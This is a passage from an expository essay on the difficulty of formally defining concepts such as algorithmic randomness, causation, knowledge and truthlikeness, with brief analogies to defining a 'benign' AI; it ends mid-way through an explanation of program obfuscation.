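Ville's sequence fails a test of this kind. Let Uₙ contain the sequences in which heads never lead during the first 4ⁿ flips. For n = 1, 6 of the 16 possible strings of four flips qualify, so the probability is 0.375, below the limit of 1/2. For n = 2, the probability is about 0.196, below the limit of 1/4. The probability stays within the limit for every n, and Ville's sequence is in every Uₙ.

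Martin-Löf proved that there is also a universal test, which rejects every sequence that any of the tests rejects. A fair coin therefore produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1. Franklin and Porter (2020), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, call Martin-Löf's definition the first whose random sequences all obey the standard statistical laws.

The definition also matches two other ideas of randomness. One is that a random sequence has no short description. Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program that prints 50,000 heads can be very short, but a program that prints the results of 50,000 real coin flips will almost certainly have to contain most of those results. Most strings have no short description because there are far more strings than short programs. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be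 printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

For an infinite sequence, write K(n) for the length of the shortest program that prints the first n flips. Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant c such that

K(n) ≥ n − c for every n.

The theorem requires a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. Without that restriction, no sequence meets the condition, as Martin-Löf had found when he first tried to define randomness this way.

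The other idea is that nobody can get rich by betting on a random sequence. Since Uₙ has a probability of at most 2^(−n), a gambler with $1 can arrange to have at least $2^n on every sequence in it. For example, if U₃ contains the sequences that begin with three heads, the gambler bets everything on heads for each of the first three tosses and ends up with $8. Schnorr proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no martingale (a betting strategy at fair odds) of a certain type makes unlimited money on it. For these martingales, a program can produce better and better underestimates of the gambler's money, though it may be unable to compute how close they are.

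### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr was dissatisfied with those martingales because he saw no reason to allow estimates from below but not from above. Martin-Löf's tests have the same asymmetry. The program may keep adding strings to Uₙ forever, and although the probability of Uₙ never exceeds 2^(−n), it may not be computable.

In 1971 Schnorr argued that a sequence should count as random unless some effective process can show that it isn't, because without such a process it behaves like a random sequence. He therefore required that a program be able to compute the probability of each Uₙ. In terms of betting, a program must be able to compute the gambler's money to any desired accuracy, and the winnings must grow fast enough for somebody to notice.

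These requirements leave fewer tests, so more sequences pass. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is Schnorr random, but some Schnorr random sequences are not Martin-Löf random. Keeping the requirement about computing the gambler's money but dropping the one about speed gives another definition, computable randomness, which is strictly between the two in strength.

In 2008, Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein criticized Martin-Löf's definition as too broad. For some Martin-Löf random sequences, a program can guess each flip and revise the guess finitely many times until it is right, although the program cannot determine which revision is the last. They thought such a sequence had too much structure to be random and preferred a narrower definition called weak 2-randomness.

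Zaffora Blando finds neither criticism decisive. Schnorr wanted evidence of non-randomness to be physically obtainable, but it is not clear why he then allowed programs that take an impractically long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* makes the more general objection to Schnorr that having a property is different from there being good evidence of it.

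### Is one of the definitions correct?

Some authors defend a counterpart of the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a sequence is intuitively random exactly when it is Martin-Löf random. They point out that definitions based on tests, short descriptions and betting all give the same random sequences, much as different definitions of computability give the same functions. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) presents Martin-Löf's definition as exactly what von Mises wanted.

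It is hard to be sure what von Mises wanted. In 1919 he wrote that the fifth decimal places in a table of logarithms look roughly like a collective. A program can compute logarithms, so an endless version of that table would not be random under any definition based on computable tests.

Agreement between definitions is also weaker evidence here than it was for computability. Zaffora Blando notes that mathematicians have since characterized Schnorr randomness in terms of tests, program length and betting as well. If such agreement showed that a definition was correct, it would show that two incompatible definitions were correct. In *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness* (2021), Christopher Porter also denies that such equivalences are evidence that a definition captures the intuitive conception of randomness.

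In his dissertation, *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness* (2012), Porter sets out what he calls the Justificatory Challenge. Anyone who claims that a definition captures the intuitive conception of randomness must first describe that conception precisely enough to rule out rival definitions. Turing did something like this for computability when he analyzed what a person with pencil and paper can do. For randomness, people start from different ideas, such as typical behavior or unpredictability, and each idea leaves open how powerful the tests or the gamblers should be.

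Porter concludes that no definition both picks out a definite collection of sequences and captures everything that mathematicians have found significant about randomness. He calls this the No-Thesis Thesis. In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), he proposes asking which kind of "almost everywhere" theorem each definition describes, instead of judging definitions by intuition.

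One such theorem is that a function whose total rise and fall is finite has a definite slope at almost every point. The points between 0 and 1 where every *computable* function of this kind has a slope are exactly those whose binary digits form a Martin-Löf random sequence. For a narrower class of functions, they are exactly the points whose digits are Schnorr random. Each definition is the right one for its own theorem, and neither theorem is a better guide to what "random" means.

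Some definitions are still better than others for some purposes. Zaffora Blando compares them on six properties that mathematicians want from a definition of randomness and finds that Martin-Löf's does best, with Schnorr's close behind. Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, uses three properties on which Martin-Löf's definition has no clear advantage, and considers a consensus unlikely.

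### Which conclusions depended on the definition

The definitions agree on some claims about random sequences of fair coin flips and disagree on others:

| Claim about every random sequence | Schnorr random | Martin-Löf random | Weakly 2-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program can print it | True | True | True |
| The proportion of heads approaches 1/2 | True | True | True |
| Heads are in the lead at some point | True | True | True |
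| No computable selection rule disturbs the proportion | False | True | True |
| No program can work out the odd-numbered flips from the even-numbered ones | False | True | True |
| No program can find every flip by revising its guesses | False | False | True |

Ville's judgment that heads must sometimes lead was therefore safe, although he made it 27 years before Martin-Löf's definition. He relied on one explicit property that has probability zero and that a simple program can test for, so his judgment didn't depend on which other tests a later definition allowed. The rules for adding and multiplying probabilities were also safe, because Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, which most mathematicians adopted, yield the same rules without defining a random sequence.

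Von Mises's starting principle did turn out to depend on the definition. For some Schnorr random sequences, a computable selection rule disturbs the proportion of heads. A rule that selects infinitely many flips however the coin lands, such as "take every prime-numbered flip", cannot do this, but von Mises's principle covered other rules as well. The encyclopedia treats this as the strongest reason to think that Schnorr's definition is wrong. It would have been hard to predict in 1919 that the principle would be less secure than Ville's later point about the lead.

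The three definitions in the table are nested, since every weakly 2-random sequence is Martin-Löf random and every Martin-Löf random sequence is Schnorr random. A proof that all Schnorr random sequences have some property therefore covers the other two definitions. An existence proof is most useful for the narrowest definition, because a weakly 2-random sequence with some property is also random under the other two. Somebody who argues before a definition has settled can likewise use the broadest plausible meaning for claims about everything the word covers and the narrowest for claims that such a thing exists.

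The precaution requires a decision about which meanings are plausible. A definition that Stuart Kurtz studied in 1981 is broader than Schnorr's and includes some sequences in which the proportion of heads never converges. If it belongs in the table, the second row is no longer true under every definition. Franklin and Porter consider it reasonable to say that Kurtz's definition is not a "proper" notion of randomness. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on the informal notion. Anyone who claimed that a conclusion about "benign" AI holds under every reasonable definition would have to make the same kind of judgment, with much less agreement about the clear cases.

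## Causation: a partial success

Mathematicians have several definitions of randomness, each suited to different theorems. The word "cause" also has more than one definition, but this is because people use it to ask two kinds of question. A doctor who asks whether an operation causes recovery wants to know what would happen if surgeons performed it on more patients. A court that asks whether a driver's speeding caused a crash wants to explain a single past event. The doctor's kind of question has been formalized well enough that researchers in medicine, genetics and economics now use the mathematics. Researchers are still revising their definitions for the court's kind.

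### What would happen if somebody intervened

A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. In probability theory, P(storm | low reading) is the probability of a storm when the reading is low. The computer scientist Judea Pearl added the notation P(storm | do(low reading)) for the probability of a storm if somebody forces the reading to be low.

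Working out the effect of an action requires a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Pearl developed the mathematics of these graphs, as did the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Forcing a variable to a value overrides whatever normally determines it, so the do-operator deletes every arrow that points to that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. For example, air pressure influences both a barometer's needle and the weather, and deleting the arrow from pressure to the needle leaves nothing that connects the needle to the weather.

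A well-known example uses data on kidney stones from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986). Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture. Doctors counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm three months later.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
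| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B on small stones and on large ones, but worse overall. This happened because large stones are harder to treat, and three-quarters of the patients who had A had them, compared with under a quarter of those who had B.

Suppose that stone size influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that treatment influences the outcome. The probability of any combination is then a product with one factor for each variable:

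P(size) × P(treatment | size) × P(success | treatment, size)

If a hospital gave everyone treatment A, size would no longer influence the choice, so the middle factor drops out. Adding up the two sizes gives

P(success | do(A)) = P(small) × P(success | A, small) + P(large) × P(success | A, large)

Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the result for A is 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 83%. The same calculation for B gives 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 78%. Statisticians call this adjusting for stone size. It compares the treatments on the same mix of patients, and A does better.

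The numbers alone don't justify the adjustment. Suppose doctors had chosen treatments by tossing a coin, and the first two rows of the table recorded whether a patient had slight or severe swelling a week later. Treatment would then influence swelling, and swelling would influence success. Adjusting for swelling would remove part of the treatment's effect, so the overall figures would be the right ones and B would be better. Both graphs fit the table equally well, so no statistical test on these data could distinguish them. People can choose between them only because they know that a stone's size precedes its treatment. They also have to assume that nothing else, such as the patient's general health, influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2002) described the task as combining facts with causal premises to reach conclusions that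 neither would support alone.

### When the rules are complete

Often nobody has measured the variable that needs adjusting for. In 1995 Pearl published three rules, called the do-calculus, for rewriting expressions that contain "do". Roughly, they are:

1. Drop an observation if it carries no further information about the outcome.
2. Replace an intervention on a variable with an observation of it, if only arrows leading out of the variable connect it to the outcome.
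3. Drop an intervention if it has no effect on the outcome.

The graph determines when each rule applies. If the rules remove every "do", researchers can calculate the effect from ordinary data without an experiment.

Suppose that an unknown gene influences both smoking and cancer, and that smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. Researchers can't adjust for the gene, but they can measure how smoking affects tar, because the gene influences tar only through smoking. They can also measure how tar affects cancer, by adjusting for smoking. The rules show how to combine the two results into the effect of smoking on cancer.

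If nobody had measured tar, the rules would give no answer, either because they are too weak or because the data don't determine the effect. An effect is identifiable if any two models with the same graph and the same probabilities for the observed variables give the same value for it. Pearl conjectured that the rules produce a formula for every identifiable effect, so that they fail only when the data don't determine the effect. Huang and Valtorta proved this in 2006 in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently.

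This is a strong result, comparable to Gödel's completeness theorem for logic, but it assumes the graph is already known. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed methods for inferring graphs from data. These methods can often narrow down the possible graphs, but they also need assumptions, and the kidney stone table shows how two graphs can remain possible.

In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) point out that "complete" also lacked a definition for identification problems in general. They define it, confirm the earlier results under their definition, and show that the rules are not complete when the data may come from any collection of separate sources, each covering only some of the variables.

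Their counterexample has four variables, which could be the answers to yes-or-no questions about health. Suppose a hidden trait influences whether people smoke and whether they drink. Smoking influences whether they cough, and drinking influences whether they have liver trouble. One survey asks about smoking and drinking, another about smoking and liver trouble, and another about drinking and coughing. No survey asks about both coughing and liver trouble, but together they determine how often the two occur in the same person. The correlation between coughing and liver trouble is

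(smoking–liver correlation × drinking–cough correlation) / smoking–drinking correlation

If these are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, for instance, the answer is 0.05. If smoking and drinking are uncorrelated, the formula divides by zero, but the answer is zero. The do-calculus and the ordinary rules of probability can only produce a single formula that uses addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no such formula works in every case.

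The philosopher Frederick Eberhardt said in an interview with Richard Marshall that causal graphs give no necessary and sufficient conditions for being a cause. They connect probabilities, interventions and claims about what would have happened, much as Kolmogorov's axioms let people calculate with probabilities without settling what probability is. An arrow in a graph already means "directly influences", so the graph cannot explain what influence is. The mathematics succeeded partly because it left that question out.

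### What caused this particular event

Philosophers call the court's question one of actual causation. Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, under which the speeding caused the crash if the crash would not have happened without the speeding.

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis made this idea more precise. "Without the speeding, there would have been no crash" is true if there is no crash in the possible worlds that are most like ours except that the driver doesn't speed. Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of such dependences links them. This gives the right answer in some cases where the simple test fails. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands by to throw only if she doesn't. The bottle would still have broken without her throw. But her rock is in the air only because she threw it, and the breaking depends on her rock being in the air, since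 Billy has put his own rock down by then. Her throw is therefore linked to the breaking by a chain and counts as a cause.

Now suppose both children throw. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't. But Billy's rock was right behind hers, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown, or if her rock had vanished just before impact. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on the last event in the chain that began with her throw.

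Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published a definition in 2001 that handles this case. It starts from a model, a list of variables with an equation for each. For the bottle, the equations are:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

An event X is then an actual cause of an outcome E if it meets three conditions:

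1. X and E both happened.
2. There is some way of setting some of the other variables, possibly to values they didn't actually have, such that (a) E would not happen without X, and (b) E would still happen with X, even if any of the remaining variables went back to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" could be the cause of a fire.)

Suppose Billy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and not otherwise, so her throw is a cause. Condition 2(b) rules out the parallel argument for Billy's throw, which supposes that Suzy doesn't throw. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If the variable for whether his rock hits is reset to its actual value while Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

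### Two revisions

In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 definition. Alice loads Ben's gun, but Ben never fires it. Carla loads and fires her own gun, and a prisoner dies. If Ben had fired and Carla hadn't, the prisoner's death would have depended on Alice loading Ben's gun. Under the definition, her loading the gun therefore counts as a cause of the actual death, even though Ben never fired it.

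Halpern and Pearl blocked this in the 2005 version of their paper, *Causes and Explanations*. Condition 2(b) now also has to hold when only some of the changes are made. If Carla doesn't fire and Ben does what he actually did, nobody fires and the prisoner lives, even though Alice loaded the gun, so the condition fails and her action no longer counts as a cause.

The revision may have been unnecessary. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) showed that one can keep the 2001 definition and add a variable to the model instead. If the model includes a variable for whether a bullet from Ben's gun hits the prisoner, that variable can be reset to its actual value, "no", and the original condition 2(b) then excludes Alice as a cause.

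Other counterexamples followed, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) replaced condition 2 with a simpler one. E must fail to happen without X, and we may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Suzy's throw meets this condition because Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove her throw, the bottle survives. Billy's throw doesn't meet it, because the bottle would still shatter without his throw, whichever variables we held fixed.

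| Is this a cause? | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, of the shattering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's throw, of the shattering | No | No | No |
| Loading the unfired gun, of the death | Yes | No | No |
| Lightning, of a forest fire that a dropped match would have started anyway | Yes | Yes | Only part of a cause |
| An antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned, of the drinker's survival | Yes | Yes | Only part of a cause |

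Under the 2015 definition, the cause of the fire is the lightning and the match together, because preventing the fire would have required removing both. Similarly, the cause of the survival is the antidote and the absence of poison together.

The last two rows show a difficulty that no revision of this kind can remove. Most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire but would not call the antidote a cause of the survival. Yet the equations have the same form. The forest burns if there is lightning or a match, and the drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison. In each story both conditions hold. A definition based only on the equations and what actually happened must treat the lightning and the antidote alike, so it will contradict one of the two judgments.

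One remedy is to add information about what is normal and count an alternative only if it is at least as normal as what happened. This excludes the antidote as a cause, because the relevant alternative involves a poisoning. But Halpern proved that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition, and this no longer holds once the normality condition is added. If a gardener waters some plants every day, forgetting would be less normal than watering, so the watering would not count as a cause of the plants' survival.

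The other remedy is to add variables, as with Ben's bullet. Halpern showed that adding more and more variables, without changing the relations among the old ones, can switch the answer between "yes" and "no" infinitely often. Under suitable assumptions about normality, the answer can change only once, from "yes" to "no". He also accepts that the choice of model is partly subjective. Halpern and Pearl had called this dependence on the model a feature, because it lets people argue about which model represents the situation better. People do argue that way in court, but two lawyers who wanted opposite verdicts could each look for a model that supports theirs, and the definition would not settle which model to use.

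### Where the debate stands

Halpern wrote that he would ideally prove one version right, but knew no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls a universal definition elusive and notes that some authors now argue for several notions of actual causation instead of one. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) offers a more general definition, which covers Lewis's possible worlds as well as equations, but it leaves the user to choose the set of permitted alternatives, which is what the three Halpern–Pearl versions disagree about.

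In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026), Sander Beckers examines seven definitions of causation that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed between 2020 and 2025. Andreas and Günther presented some of them as rivals, based on different ideas of what a cause is. Beckers proves that their latest definition gives the same verdicts in every model as one of those supposed rivals, and also the same verdicts as a definition of the counterfactual type they had argued against.

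Beckers also finds that they changed their minds about the test cases. In one, an engineer switches a train to another track, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives anyway. In another, an event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. Their earlier papers distinguish the two cases by the structure of the equations, and their later papers by what is normal. Either choice leads to verdicts that are wrong by their own standards on cases they had used as evidence.

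People who need a definition for practical work simply choose one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the 2015 version, while *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) sets out all three versions and applies actual causation to diagrams of how equipment fails.

The doctor had a clear task, which was to predict the result of an action. If somebody doubts that treatment A would succeed in about 83% of such patients, a hospital can assign treatments at random and count the successes. No experiment could settle the case of Suzy and Billy, because everyone already agrees about who threw, which rock hit, and what would have happened if either child had held back. A definition can then be checked only against people's judgments about cases, which vary and change.

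In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) also tries to define actual causation by its function instead of from examples. He argues that statements about actual causes help people learn and communicate a causal model. On his definition, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in some suitably simplified version of the model. In the bottle example, one simplification removes the arrow from Billy's rock to the shattering and leaves open what happens when Suzy's rock misses. The bottle might then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Critics who agree that the concept is for learning and communicating models can test the definition against that function, and not only against their intuitions. A court deciding who pays for a broken bottle uses the concept for a different purpose and may need a different definition.

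## Notions that resisted formal definition

Philosophers keep finding counterexamples to definitions of actual causation, as they did earlier with definitions of knowledge. Other notions have resisted definition for different reasons. Karl Popper's definition of closeness to the truth turned out to be useless for comparing false theories, which was its main purpose. AI researchers' rules for how facts persist over time allowed a sequence of events that nobody had intended. Cryptographers defined what it means for a program to be unreadable, then proved that no method could make every program unreadable in that sense.

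### Knowledge

To know something, a person has to believe it, and it has to be true. True belief isn't enough, because a belief can be true by luck. In the 1950s the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer each added a third condition, roughly that the belief is justified. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that the three conditions together are still not enough.

In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge.

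Such cases are much older than Gettier's paper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) points out. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who mistake a mirage for water and then find real water under a rock at the same spot. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right.

Smith reasons from a falsehood, that Jones will get the job, so requiring that a person not infer the belief from anything false would exclude his case. It would not exclude a case that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry is driving through a county full of fake barns, fronts that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. He infers nothing from a falsehood, yet he doesn't seem to know that it is a barn, since he would have believed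 the same about any of the fakes. The case also counts against the simplest version of a theory that Goldman had defended in 1967, that the fact has to cause the belief, because the real barn does cause Henry's belief. Requiring a reliable method doesn't help either, since eyesight is usually reliable.

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. Saul Kripke replied by changing Henry's story so that the fakes are always green and real barns are always red. If there were no red barn in front of Henry, he would not think he saw one, so he passes Nozick's test for "that is a red barn". He can still fail it for "that is a barn", because there might have been a green fake in the same place. Henry would then know that he sees a red barn without knowing that he sees a barn.

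Ernest Sosa suggested in 1999 that for a person to know something, their belief should be safe, meaning that it is true in all nearby possible situations where they hold it. The vagueness of "nearby" makes this condition harder to refute, because when a critic describes a situation where the belief would have been false, a defender can answer that it isn't near enough. Timothy Williamson, who accepts that knowledge requires safety, wrote that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether their belief is safe. Safety in that sense can't define knowledge, because the definition would be circular. A definition of "benign" as "harmless in all realistic situations" would also be circular if people decided which situations were realistic by asking where a benign AI could be expected to cope.

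After three decades of repairs, Linda Zagzebski explained in 1994 why they kept failing. Suppose somebody defines knowledge as justified true belief plus some extra condition X, and X doesn't guarantee truth. A critic can then build a counterexample in two steps:

1. Describe a person whose belief is justified and meets X but is false. Mary, for instance, has good eyesight and sees her husband's brother in the living room, whom she mistakes for her husband.
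2. Change the story so that the belief is true by luck. Her husband is also in the living room, where she hasn't noticed him.

Zagzebski's recipe was more useful than another counterexample because philosophers could use it to see which repairs were not worth trying. One way to avoid the counterexamples it produces is to require justification that guarantees truth, but most philosophers think people can know things on weaker evidence. Another is to require that the belief not be true by luck, but then philosophers must say which kinds of luck count, since someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and reads it can know what it says.

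No definition of knowledge has won wide acceptance. In 1990, Edward Craig proposed starting from the concept's purpose, which he took to be identifying reliable informants, and tolerating some counterexamples. Williamson treats knowledge as a basic notion that needs no definition. Nearly all philosophers, including Williamson, accept that whatever a person knows is true. An argument that relies only on this premise doesn't need a definition of knowledge. Similarly, a safety argument that relies only on one property that every benign AI has may not need a full definition of "benign".

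### Closeness to the truth

Popper thought that even the best scientific theories would probably turn out to be false, and he wanted to explain how science could make progress anyway. There are eight planets in the solar system. The claim that there are nine is false, but it is much closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine billion. Popper tried to define "closer to the truth" by comparing what follows from each theory. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

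- every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A,
- every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B, and
- A has an extra true consequence or B has an extra false one.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition of truthlikeness, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short version of the proof.

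First suppose that A has a true consequence a that B lacks. The statement "a and f" is false and follows from A. It doesn't follow from B, because otherwise a would follow from B too. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks, which the definition forbids.

Suppose instead that B has a false consequence g that A lacks. In standard logic, "if f, then g" is true because f is false. This statement follows from B because g does, but it doesn't follow from A, because A also implies f and would then imply g. So B has a true consequence that A lacks, which the definition also forbids.

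For an example of each half, suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Someone who moves from "it is cold" to "it is cold and rainy" gains the truth "it is rainy" but also the falsehood "it is cold and rainy". Someone who moves from "it is cold and dry" to "it is cold" drops the falsehood "it is dry" but also loses the truth "if it is cold, it is dry".

It took more than ten years for anyone to refute Popper's definition, although the proof uses only elementary logic. Testing the definition on theories about the planets would have revealed the problem sooner. The better theory falsely implies that there are nine planets, and the worse one doesn't imply this, so the better theory isn't closer to the truth by Popper's definition. The lack of a published counterexample was therefore poor evidence for the definition.

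The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) recounts that Popper was tempted to compare theories by their true consequences alone. But then adding arbitrary claims to any false theory would bring it closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) reports that Popper responded to the theorem by saying that a precise definition wasn't necessary. That may be true of the everyday notion, since we can still see without a definition that the green cheese claim doesn't bring the theory closer to the truth. The response is a weaker defense of his claim about scientific progress, which requires comparing theories that are much harder to judge intuitively.

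Later philosophers tried counting a theory's errors instead. If it is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Miller objected that the count depends on the choice of words. He defined "Minnesotan" weather as weather that is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "Arizonan" weather as weather that is hot if and only if it is windy. Anyone can describe the same weather in these terms:

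| | Usual words | Errors | Miller's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| One theory | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Another theory | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The theory that comes out better in the usual words comes out worse in Miller's. There is no purely logical reason to prefer either vocabulary. "Minnesotan" may seem like an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan". Some philosophers reply that words such as "hot" describe real features of the world, unlike words such as "Minnesotan". If so, defining closeness to the truth first requires an account of which features are real.

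Even people who agree on the vocabulary have to decide how to score a theory that leaves something open. "Cold and dry" doesn't specify whether it is windy. If we average the errors over both possibilities, it scores 2.5 errors and is closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still", which scores 3. Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure, which also rewards a theory for being informative, reverses this order.

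Rudolf Carnap met a similar obstacle in his inductive logic, an attempt to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis in terms of logical form. In 1955 Nelson Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form and fit the same evidence, but make different predictions about emeralds nobody has examined yet. Carnap had to specify which predicates his logic could start from, and people choose those predicates using the informal sense of good evidence that the logic was supposed to replace.

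### The Yale shooting problem

If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, he is still awake afterwards. A program that reasons in ordinary logic can't conclude this without an axiom stating that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. It would also need axioms for the other things that breakfast doesn't change, such as whether the front door is locked or what color the house is. AI researchers call this the frame problem.

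John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, instead proposed one general rule, that a fact true before an event stays true after it unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. The program should then assume as few abnormalities as the axioms permit. Logics that allow such assumptions are called nonmonotonic, because new information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a very short story. A man is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits a while and then shoots him. Their axioms say, in effect:

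1. The man is alive at the start.
2. After somebody loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If somebody shoots the man with a loaded gun, he dies, and this is an abnormality.
4. Facts persist unless there is an abnormality.

Everyone expects the shot to kill the man. That version of events has one abnormality, his death. In another version, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. That version also has only one abnormality. No version has fewer, so the rule of minimizing abnormalities gives no reason to prefer the first to the second. The rule implies only that the man is either alive or dead after the shot.

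Hanks and McDermott showed that the same thing happens in three different logics. McDermott had developed one of them with Jon Doyle, so he was partly refuting his own work. People had disagreed about Henry and the barns, but nobody disagreed about the right answer here. Researchers had assumed that "as few abnormalities as possible" expressed what they meant by "things usually stay the same", and they mostly hadn't checked this on practical problems.

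Researchers soon proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham suggested assuming that abnormalities happen as late as possible, so that the gun stays loaded during the wait and the man dies. Vladimir Lifschitz extended McCarthy's logic so that a user could state such an order of priority. Hanks and McDermott objected that the order now determined the conclusion. Somebody had to choose it by already knowing which conclusions were reasonable, and the logic only recorded the choice. They also admitted that the order wouldn't always be right. If several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think that the gun was no longer loaded.

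Henry Kautz found a simpler case in which the order gives the wrong answer. Somebody parks a car in the morning and finds it missing in the evening. If changes happen as late as possible, the thief must have taken it just before the owner returned.

McDermott had belonged to a group of researchers who hoped to write down common-sense knowledge as logical axioms before anyone wrote programs to use it. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he argued that this could not work, because too little of people's reasoning is deduction. Doyle, in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), largely agreed about deduction but thought McDermott had given up too much. Doyle still wanted researchers to specify what a program should do before building it. He conceded that most of the known formal concepts seemed inadequate for this, and saw the search for better ones as a mathematical project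 in its own right.

McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, was more optimistic. His group alone had produced two formalisms that solved the shooting problem, and he expected McDermott to find new problems that would take longer to solve. He also defended giving ordinary words narrower technical meanings, which he considered harmless as long as nobody tries to "sneak the extra connotations back in later" without changing the axioms. A safety argument that switches between two meanings of "benign" violates this condition.

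Three years later, Baker and Ginsberg noted in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* that there had been so many responses that it was hard to imagine what another could contribute. Their own response was based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. In 1991 Raymond Reiter described a solution for cases where one can list, for each fact, every action that changes it. If the only ways to unload a gun are to fire it or take out the bullets, waiting leaves it loaded. This works well for a warehouse robot whose designers know all the relevant actions, but it is much less useful for common sense in general, where nobody can complete the list.

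### Unreadable programs

A company may want to sell a program without letting customers find out how it works. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is "unreadable". In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues studied the natural formal definition of "unreadable", which requires the rewritten program to be a "virtual black box". Anything people can efficiently work out from the program's text, they should also be able to work out just by running it on inputs of their choice.

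They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The main idea needs only two programs, C and D, which share two long random passwords, a and b:

- C outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0.
- D takes the text of another program as its input and runs that program on a. If the result is b, D outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0.

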